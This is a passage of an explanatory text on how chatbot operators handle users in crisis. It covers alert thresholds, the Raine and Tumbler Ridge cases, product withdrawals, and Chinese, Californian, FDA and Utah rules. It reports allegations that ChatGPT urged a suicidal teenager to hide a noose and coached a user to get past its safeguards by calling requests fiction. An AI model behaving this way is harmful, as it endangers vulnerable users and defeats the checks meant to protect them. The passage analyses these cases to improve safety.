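Suppose that *L* is 10,000. Showing a helpline number might cause 1 unit of annoyance to a pupil who is fine and prevent 1% of the harm to one who isn't, so the operator should show it whenever *p* is above about 1%. If alerting parents causes 250 units of harm to a pupil who is fine and prevents 10% of the harm to one who isn't, the threshold is 20%. If a police visit causes 2,000 units and prevents 20%, it is 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why each response needs its own threshold. About 9% of the helper's first alarms are right, which is enough to show a helpline number but not to alert parents. After the second check 64% are right, which is enough for an alert. That figure doesn't by itself justify a police visit, because the alarms are for suicidal thoughts of any kind and few of the pupils will be in immediate danger.

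If a pupil is suicidal because a parent is violent, alerting that parent may make matters worse. In that case *e* is negative, and no degree of certainty justifies the alert. The formula doesn't account for pupils who would stop confiding in the helper if they heard that it reports to parents.

Even the milder steps can upset users. In September 2025 OpenAI began routing messages that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which is slower because it works through a problem before answering. Some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. They might have minded less if an on-screen notice had explained the change.

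Pausing a conversation is harder to judge. It stops a model whose safeguards are weakening from doing more damage, but someone who has just written that they want to die may take it as another rejection. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some Claude models end conversations in its consumer apps. It intended this for persistently abusive users and tells the models not to do it when someone may be about to hurt themselves or others. The homework helper could instead refuse to say any more about methods of suicide but keep the conversation open and show a button that calls a helpline.

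### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT as they happened. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The complaint also alleges that he uploaded photographs of injuries to his neck in March and that the system recognised the injuries. His last photograph, of a noose, scored 0% for self-harm. According to the complaint,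 OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

These are the family's allegations, and no court has found them to be true. The complaint says that Adam's use had grown to more than 300 chats a day by April. If those "chats" are messages, he was sending about 2,100 a week, and 20 flags would be about 1% of them. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would produce as many flags for an equally heavy user who was well. If the figures are right, the 23 messages above 90% and the photographs of injuries are stronger evidence, because they are much harder to explain as false alarms. A rule that sent any such photograph to a human reviewer would have brought Adam to someone's attention in March.

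OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court, filed in November 2025, the company says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says he told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company argues that he broke the terms of use and got around the safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that need more context.

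The legal dispute is largely about cause, but an operator can learn from the case without settling that question. Even if ChatGPT did suggest help more than 100 times, it should have been clear by the twentieth that the suggestion was not working and that Adam needed something else. OpenAI's point about the filters has a similar weakness. A teenager who presents questions about suicide as fiction may be breaking a rule, but he is also in danger, and the operator should respond mainly to the danger.

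The Raines argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. According to them, OpenAI's guidelines until May 2024 required ChatGPT to refuse to engage with self-harm, and a new version then required it to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". They see the change as a way to keep people using the product. A suicidal person may have nobody else to talk to, which is a respectable reason to stay in the conversation, but staying didn't rule out bringing in someone else.

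Adam's parents had no such channel. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, five months after he died (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). The complaint quotes a message in which Adam said he wanted someone to find the noose and try to stop him, and ChatGPT's reply urging him not to leave it out. A message like Adam's comes close to asking for an alert, and an operator could treat it as consent to contact someone the user trusts.

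The lawsuit is still pending. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 other cases against OpenAI and stayed all 12 until a judge was assigned to the joint proceeding. OpenAI had supported joining the cases, and Adam's father had opposed it. At the end of that month, OpenAI expected a judge to be assigned within days and said the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file new cases.

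### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using the chatbot, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

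OpenAI said after the shooting that its systems for detecting violent misuse had flagged the first account. The Wall Street Journal reported that the account's user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees had discussed what to do, and that some had wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided not to because it had not found a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its threshold for a referral.

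Taken literally, the word "imminent" excluded her because the attack was eight months away. The threshold suits a person who says they are leaving the house with a gun, but it works badly for someone who returns to the same violent idea for months. Police may be able to do more in the second case because they have time to act.

The ban did little to make anyone safer. Suspending an account stops the product from helping a dangerous person, unless they open another, but it leaves the person as dangerous as before. It also ends the monitoring of that account. OpenAI found her second account only after the police had named her. An operator that bans someone for violence should therefore decide at the same time, as a separate question, whether to tell anyone else.

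OpenAI should not necessarily report everyone it bans. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the account holders later attack someone. If the company reported them all, police would receive 5,000 reports for each attacker, most of them about novelists, gamers and angry people who will never hurt anybody. If reviewers could narrow the 10,000 to 100 that still included both attackers, one report in 50 would be about a future attacker, and police might reasonably want to see all 100. The disagreement among OpenAI's employees suggests that this account already stood out from the rest.

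Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for referrals more flexible, and that it would set up a direct contact with Canadian police and get better at finding banned users who return. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. In the spring, Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

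Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI and Altman tried to keep the chat logs secret, but that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered them released to the public on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives. The judge said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

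Some of the logs have already leaked. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get past its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI also missed an earlier chance, before its decision about the police, since a better reply or a more careful model might have made a difference much sooner.

OpenAI faces a similar claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument is harder to make when a company has already banned the person for violent content.

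### OpenAI's procedure for bans, appeals and referrals

In April 2026 OpenAI described how it handles threats of violence. Its software uses classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and a tool that compares files with known harmful ones. The staff who review flagged conversations also look for patterns in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for closer review.

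A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones. If a user appeals, OpenAI reviews the decision again. When a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further, using structured criteria to assess the risk. If it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

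OpenAI's description still uses the word "imminent", but a user no longer has to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will treat the risk as imminent and credible. This lets reviewers act on a case like Van Rootselaar's, and it also makes the outcome depend more on who is reviewing. The description sets no time limit for any step and includes no figures for how many people OpenAI has banned or referred.

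Anthropic is more open about the results of its bans. It regularly publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. The share of appeals that succeed gives a poor estimate of wrongful bans, since some people with a good case never appeal and many bans are for spam or fraud. When a classifier detects signs of suicide or self-harm, it displays a banner with helplines. The banner works at any hour without a stranger reading the conversation, but nobody checks whether the user called.

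OpenAI's threshold for calling the police concerns danger to others. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. This policy is defensible because armed officers are often the wrong people to send to someone in despair, and an operator may have an outdated address or none. It is usually better to reach someone who knows the person.

If OpenAI's software and trained reviewers find possible signs that a teenager is in acute distress, a parent with a linked account gets an alert by email, text message, phone notification or some combination of these. OpenAI shares only what the parent needs to know to support the teenager, and parents cannot read the conversations. This protects the teenager's privacy, although a parent who receives a short warning will probably want to know more.

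OpenAI announced in February 2026 that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user might need support. Letting users choose the contact avoids the danger of alerting an abusive relative. The feature does not help users who don't name a contact, and the loneliest users may not have anyone to choose.

### Taking a companion away

Disabling a feature or withdrawing a product affects every user, including those it was helping. The best-known example is Replika, a companion chatbot made by Luka. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, users around the world found that Replika no longer took part in erotic role-play and changed the subject instead, even with people who had used it as an affectionate companion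 for years.

Luka had regarded the change as removing one feature, but many users described it as a bereavement, and the moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted details of suicide helplines. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users felt their companion had become somebody else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one.

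In late March Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before 1 February. This is a useful compromise when the main risk of a feature is that people become attached to it, because it keeps new users from forming the attachment without abruptly taking the feature away from existing users. It would be a bad compromise for a feature that puts people in immediate danger, because the people most exposed to the feature would keep it.

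The GPT-4o case shows that how a company withdraws a model matters. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice, then restored it to paying users within days because so many people objected. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people relied on the model for work, while others regarded it as a companion. Lai concluded that giving users no choice helped turn individual complaints into an organised campaign.

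OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people, and those who had stayed with an old model were probably more attached to it than most. Two weeks gave any who regarded it as a friend little time to get used to losing it.

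The same model, GPT-4o, is at the centre of the coordinated lawsuits, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs. Some families believe the model killed a relative, while other people grieved when it was gone. Both reactions can be justified, because an unusually warm and agreeable model may comfort one lonely person and encourage another's delusions. An average over all users would hide both effects.

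We have no good estimate of how many people such withdrawals have harmed or protected, and studies of online posts, such as the one by Do and colleagues, can't provide one. An operator could learn more by removing a feature from randomly chosen groups of users in stages, and asking those who have lost it and those who still have it how they are. This is acceptable only if the feature isn't dangerous enough to remove from everyone at once.

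A product is easiest to withdraw early on. Luke Whiting and Max Ockner, the founders who shut down their chatbot after reading users' messages, had started with several characters on Instagram, all running on Anthropic's model. Platformer describes a maths tutor, a parenting expert, a financial adviser and a life coach that attracted little interest, but a tarot reader called Iris Winter did better. Users could send a certain number of messages for free before the bot asked for a few dollars to continue.

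Under that arrangement, the best customers were the people who could not stop talking. A larger company with investors might have hired a safety team and carried on, and perhaps it could have made the product safe. Two people with a side project could not realistically look after users in serious distress. They also had few users to disappoint, none of whom had known Iris Winter for years. Closing the service after a long success would have been much harder.

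### What to settle before launch

An operator that leaves these decisions until its first emergency will have to make them with incomplete information, perhaps at night, and with a commercial interest in doing nothing. The homework helper's ten employees should therefore agree on most of them before any pupil uses the product.

A company needs to name the person who decides, and a deputy to cover holidays. That person should be able to alert a parent, disable a feature or take the service offline without asking permission, because the chief executive may be unreachable. The decision-maker should not also be responsible for increasing the number of users. For decisions that are hard to undo, such as calling the police or closing the service for good, a second person should agree if there is time.

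How quickly someone responds to an alarm depends mostly on whether anyone is at work to see it. If the person responsible works 40 hours a week, an alarm at a random hour has a 24% chance of coming while they are at work. Pupils in distress probably write mostly in the evening or at night, which would make the real chance lower. According to the complaint in the Raine case, Adam sent one of his last messages at 4:33 a.m. If nobody works weekends, an alarm at 5 p.m. on a Friday would wait 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

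The helper's second check leaves about 280 alarms a month, or nine a day. A small company could handle that with an on-call rota or pay a crisis service to cover the nights. If it can afford neither, it could have the software alert a parent automatically when the signs are very strong and no reviewer has responded within half an hour. Some of those alerts will be mistaken, so the company should either tell families that when they sign up or close the helper when nobody is on duty.

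The thresholds should be in writing, with examples of cases on either side. They should cover repetition as well as single messages. For instance, a third helpline message to the same pupil within a week could send the case to a reviewer, whatever the classifier's score. For threats to other people, the rule should specify what happens when a danger seems credible but not immediate, as with the Tumbler Ridge account. The company also needs thresholds for the product itself, such as how many similar complaints after an update trigger a rollback. OpenAI, with far more staff than the helper will have, took about three days to decide to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025.

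Before launch, the company should use fictional pupils to test every step from the first message to the alert on a parent's phone. The missing alerts on the Youth AI Safety Institute's new accounts show that a documented intervention can fail in practice.

For each decision, the company should record what the software flagged, which version of the helper was running, what the reviewer read, which options they considered, what they chose and why, how long it took, and what happened to the pupil, if known. It should also record decisions to do nothing, because those are the ones a court or a grieving family will ask about. These records will contain some of the most sensitive information the company holds, so only a few people should have access, and each entry should have a deletion date. After a year, the records might show that parents found 40 of 50 alerts helpful, or that most alerts concerned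 the same set book, which includes a suicide.

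## Laws that require both approval and continuing controls

In most places, the ten-person company behind the homework helper could legally skip these preparations. But in 2025 and 2026, China and California adopted rules that require companies to assess certain chatbots before release and keep protections in place afterwards. Medical regulators have required both for decades, though mostly for products other than chatbots.

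The table compares four sets of rules. China has a national standard for generative AI services that could influence public opinion and separate measures for services that offer continuing emotional interaction. California's SB 1119 concerns children who use companion chatbots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating illness.

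| | China's service standard | China's companion measures | California's SB 1119 | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Filing a service with the authorities | Launching a service or adding a companion feature | Releasing a new companion chatbot | Offering software meant to diagnose or treat illness |
| Who judges the evidence | The operator or an outside tester, then the authorities | The operator, which reports to the provincial regulator | The operator, and later an auditor if the company is large | The FDA |
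| What evidence | At least 90% acceptable answers to test questions, plus documents | A report on safeguards, crisis response, users and complaints | Documented evaluations of possible harms to children | Scientific evidence that probable benefits outweigh probable risks |
| What reopens it | An important model update | A major technical change, a serious risk, or growth past a set number of users | A substantial modification | A significant change outside a pre-agreed plan |
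| Duties during use | Monitoring, regular tests and complaints handling | Two-hour reminders, crisis intervention and emergency contacts | Time and memory limits, crisis referrals and parental controls | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
| Who can force it to stop | The authorities | App stores and the authorities | A court, if the Attorney General asks | The FDA |

### China's 90% test

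China's service standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing that the authorities require of public AI services, so an operator can't easily ignore it. The English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), is by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The test in Appendix B of the standard requires the operator to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly, covering 31 types of risk, from inciting subversion to invading someone's privacy. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions, drawn at random, to the model. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% must be acceptable, both when people mark the answers and when software does. Two further question banks prevent an operator from passing by making the model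 refuse everything. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of 300 that it should answer.

A parent could easily take the 90% to mean that one reply in ten is harmful. It doesn't, because somebody chose the questions to cover the risks and users choose theirs for other reasons. Let *f<sub>i</sub>* be the rate at which the model fails on risk *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* the share of test questions about that risk, and *v<sub>i</sub>* the share of real conversations in which it comes up. Then

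failure rate in the test = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>*

failure rate in use = Σ *v<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub>*

The two can be very different even if the model fails equally often on each risk in both settings. Suppose the homework helper's model scores 90% and the helper has two million conversations a month. About 200 conversations a month go wrong if one in 1,000 resembles the test questions, but only two go wrong if one in 100,000 does.

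The score can also hide a serious weakness, because all failures count equally, whether the model breaches business ethics or encourages a suicide. The standard requires only 20 questions about endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000 that is 1%, so a model that failed all 20 and nothing else would score about 99%. The eight risks grouped under "socialist core values", which range from subversion to pornography, need at least 400 questions in total.

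A larger sample would not help much with this. With 1,000 questions, a model whose true score is 89% has about a 17% chance of reaching 90% by luck, and one at 88% has a 3% chance, so the sample already measures performance on the bank quite precisely. But the bank is not a sample of what users write. The test also scores the model's raw output without the operator's filters, which might make the finished product safer. And the standard suggests training the model on questions that make it fail, so a good score means less if the operator reuses those questions in the assessment.

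The standard sensibly requires operators to watch for malicious input, evaluate the model regularly, assess it again after important updates, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. But an assessor checks the monitoring and reassessments by reading documents and records, which can show that an operator has a monitoring system and uses it, but not how many pupils in danger the system misses. In its introduction, CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

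### China's measures on companion services

Five Chinese agencies issued the companion measures in April 2026, effective 15 July. As background, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction. Educational services without such interaction are exempt, so a homework helper would be outside the rules until it began to act like a friend. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* points out that the measures offer no clear way to classify a study bot that starts doing so.

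An operator must assess its service when it launches the service or adds companion features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must also do so if there is a serious risk to national security or the public interest, or if the regulator requests an assessment. These details come from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

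The growth trigger is probably the best idea in the measures. The assessment has to cover how the operator recognises and handles users in extreme situations, how many users it has, how old they are, how long they spend on the service, and how it has dealt with complaints. At launch, the service has no usage or complaints yet, so much of the assessment can only describe plans. At 100,000 monthly users, the operator can report on both. A fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month would then cause about ten cases a month, enough for a careful operator to notice, though a fault that harms one in a million would probably still go unnoticed.

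The operator conducts this assessment itself and sends the report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews such reports on paper once a year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. According to Just Security, the measures are mainly meant to prevent dependence, but the assessment covers it only indirectly, through time spent and general safeguards. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), said that supporting standards still needed work. Until there is a standard for dependence, two companies could measure it quite differently and both report that they have it under control.

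App stores must check that an operator has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. This is a clearer task than the one Apple's reviewers have when they try out a chatbot for a few minutes. But a store can confirm that a report exists without learning how well the chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

Once the service is running, Article 18 requires the operator to remind every user about the time whenever continuous use passes two hours. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists this reminder as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence. Users who show such signs must also see a prominent notice that they are talking to an AI. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion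 services.

The measures require more of operators in a crisis than any company discussed so far has done voluntarily. Operators must ask all users, including adults, for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly shows signs of an extreme, life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, the operator must step in and promptly tell that contact. The article makes no explicit exception for a user whose guardian is the source of the danger.

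The fines are too small to matter much to a large company. An operator that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities' main power is to order an operator to stop registering users or to close the service.

The largest companies acted before they were ordered to. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported in early July that ByteDance and Alibaba were removing user-created characters from their chatbots Doubao and Qwen. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used such characters. Some had modelled their character on a dead relative or partner. Users had about ten days' notice, less than OpenAI gave before it retired GPT-4o for good. The measures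 require operators to announce a closure in advance where they can, but set no minimum period.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" require age verification, and that users or guardians generally had to switch on its mode for minors. That mode left only four characters available, all teachers or study helpers. Smaller companion apps also kept running, and nobody appears to have counted how many users moved to them.

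### California's SB 243

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). It requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in danger to a crisis service. The operator must also publish the protocol's details.

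The protocol is a condition of operating, like an approval, but no official reads it before the product launches. A company can therefore launch as quickly with a poor protocol as with a good one, and the flaws in a poor protocol may be discovered only after someone is hurt.

SB 243 gives extra protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take measures against sexually explicit material. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119* (2026), also summarises these duties. Because the duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, operators have little reason to find out how old their users are.

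### California's SB 1119

SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, removes that incentive. An operator must either determine each user's age, mostly from signals that phones and app stores provide under another California law, or give every user the protections meant for children. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The new chapter is named Adam's Law in the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026).

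Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them in writing. The assessment must describe the operator's test methods and summarise the results for each type of harm in the law: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no tests of its own. This rule is useful because a model's score depends heavily on which subjects a benchmark covers.

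The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it has found. The law sets no maximum for the risk that remains, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the measures are enough. An earlier draft would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. The legislature dropped that duty, so the final law largely requires operators to take certain steps rather than to achieve a particular level of safety for children.

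The definition of psychological harm may also leave out some of the children most at risk, because it covers only severe and foreseeable harm to "a reasonable child". Tests with simulated patients suggest that chatbots do worst with users who have psychosis or mania. A lawyer could argue that a reply that badly hurts a vulnerable teenager is outside the definition if it would not trouble most teenagers. Courts may read the phrase more broadly, since an operator with many young users can foresee that some of them will be ill.

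A substantial modification is an update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. Including performance makes this broader than a rule about design. If an operator makes a companion chatbot warmer and it then makes more mistakes, as in the experiments on warm models, that is arguably a material change even though no feature is new. But the operator will know about the change only if it tests both versions, and an operator that believes an update is minor has no obvious reason to do so. It is also unclear what happens when a supplier changes the underlying model without notice.

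### Limits and crisis duties for children

SB 1119 sets unusually specific defaults for children's use of companion chatbots. A session can last no more than an hour, and a child can spend no more than two hours a day on an operator's companion chatbots. Notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

The memory rule has sensible exceptions. An operator may keep information it needs for the child's safety, which should allow notes like OpenAI's safety summaries. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to an old conversation if the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The operator can also switch memory on by default for this age group, but only with controls that stop memory from weakening safeguards, such as one that prevents the chatbot from returning to risky topics.

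The one-hour limit may help, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The case for switching off memory is weaker, since doing so made little difference to most results in the British experiment on warm models. The two-hour daily limit matches one that Character.AI used briefly in 2025 and would probably affect mostly the heaviest users.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively, claiming to have feelings, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Before SB 1119 passed, Just Security complained that American law dealt with suicide and sexual content but largely ignored dependence. The new law addresses much of that complaint for children in California but does nothing comparable for adults.

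When an operator decides that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It should not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, an exception that the Chinese article lacks. But the operator can satisfy this duty by showing a helpline button, which a teenager who has ignored 20 earlier referrals may also ignore. A child who has been getting steadily worse for months could also stay below the "credible and imminent" threshold, which resembles the one that kept OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge account.

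If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Parents should therefore not have to rely on finding the conversations on their child's phone.

### Audits and penalties in California

Independent audits are the law's main check on operators' own judgement. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public launch if that is later, and further audits are due every two years. The auditor reports whether the operator has established and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. The law does not require a favourable report before launch. The public sees only a high-level summary, and the Attorney General can get the full report only for cause.

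An update needs a new audit before release only if the operator's own risk assessment shows that it increases the risk to children, so an operator that overlooks a danger also avoids the audit that might have found it. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audits until 2032, which probably exempts most companion chatbot startups. The exemption is understandable, because an audit could cost a ten-person company more than it earns, but small companies are also the most likely to have the people who write a chatbot's instructions review their own work.

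The penalties can be far larger than China's. A court can impose up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left the session limit off for 10,000 children, it could owe $50 million, more than 1,600 times the largest fine under the Chinese measures. Families can also sue over actual harm. But the Attorney General has to persuade a court to stop a product, which can take months, while Chinese regulators can order it themselves.

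The law may also have accidentally created a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, as with other new California laws, but the replacement duties start six months later. Unless another law fills the gap, operators will not have to remind known minors to take breaks during those six months, although the suicide protocol and the general notice about AI will remain in force.

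### What the FDA means by reasonable assurance

Of the four regimes, the FDA's requires the strongest evidence before release. Its regulations define a reasonable assurance of safety as a finding, based on valid scientific evidence, that a device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with adequate instructions and warnings. The maker must also show that the device will meaningfully help a significant portion of the intended patients. For many devices, the maker takes an easier route and shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

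This definition is closer to "acceptable" than to "safe", since it allows harm as long as the benefits are probably greater. It also depends on the maker's intended use. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression needs the FDA's permission, but one that sells a general assistant usually does not, even if far more depressed people confide in the assistant. The company with the depression chatbot might spend years on trials while its intended patients talk to the general assistant.

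Even trials before approval miss many safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) examined 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted later withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and safety announcements, and found 123 such events affecting 71 of the treatments, or 32%. Half of those 71 had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval. Events were more frequent among psychiatric drugs and among treatments approved through a faster process.

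Only three treatments were withdrawn, and a new warning often lets doctors keep using a drug more carefully, so these results do not mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. But most of the trials behind FDA approvals include fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule for clean tests, if none of 1,000 patients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. Drug regulators found the later problems because companies had to report harm and monitoring continued for years.

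Chatbots are a harder case in one respect, because evidence about them goes out of date sooner than evidence about drugs. A drug's formula stays essentially the same after approval, so evidence from the fourth year still applies to the product that patients take in the fifth. If a chatbot received major updates as often as GPT-4o did in its first year, it would have about 20 in four years, and evidence about the first version would be of little use in judging the latest.

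### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA handles frequent updates through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022. In a plan submitted with its application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

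Suppose a health chatbot misses 11% of emergencies in tests, roughly the rate of the Indian pregnancy chatbot before its launch. Its maker wants to retrain it every three months and agrees with the FDA not to release a version that misses 14% or more. By the formula for comparing two versions, the maker would need about 1,900 emergency cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 11% to 14%. Clinicians would have to write many cases, but the maker could reuse some of them, and this would be much less work than a new application every quarter.

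The plan suits a company that trains its own model. A company that rents one can include its own changes in the plan, but not unexpected updates from its supplier. The company needs either a contract that keeps the model fixed or scheduled tests that would detect an update.

### Generative chatbots for mental health

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but no generative AI devices for mental health. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and to discuss how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription or if children used it. Members discussed trials before release, ways to transfer a patient in crisis to a person, and monitoring after release.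 The committee only advises the FDA, and the meeting did not approve or reject any product.

A month later the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot in which selected makers of digital health devices, including some for behavioural health, can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before marketing. In return, they collect and report data on how the devices perform with real patients. This could produce evidence from actual use that no trial provides. The pilot also exposes patients to devices whose benefits the FDA has not yet judged, so it makes most sense where a clinician is already looking after the patient and the worst likely outcome is that the device does nothing.

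### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a more gradual way to reduce supervision. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

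In the first stage, a physician who notices a bad prescription can stop it before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, the prescription may reach the patient first, but the physician can still correct it. If the first 100 decisions contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be 3%, and after 500 decisions without one, it could still be 0.6%. Those rates would be alarming for a system that prescribed heart drugs, but Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so a mistake will usually mean a rash or a cream that doesn't work. Limiting the system to these treatments probably improves safety more than the 500 reviews do.

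The decision to loosen supervision should depend on how often the physician rejects prescriptions, as well as on the number of patients. If the physician rejected eight of the first 100 prescriptions, they should still review the 101st before it goes out. The weekly sample also needs to be large enough for the physician to notice when the system gets worse. If an update caused errors in 1% of prescriptions, a physician who read 50 a week would have only about a 39% chance of seeing an error in the first week (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39). An operator could go back to reviewing every decision for a while after each update.

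The homework helper could also be reviewed in stages. A teacher might read every conversation with the first 100 pupils, with their parents' consent, then a large sample of later conversations, then a small one. The stages would have to differ from Utah's, because the helper would be uselessly slow if teachers had to approve each reply in advance.

### The EU's rules for ordinary chatbots

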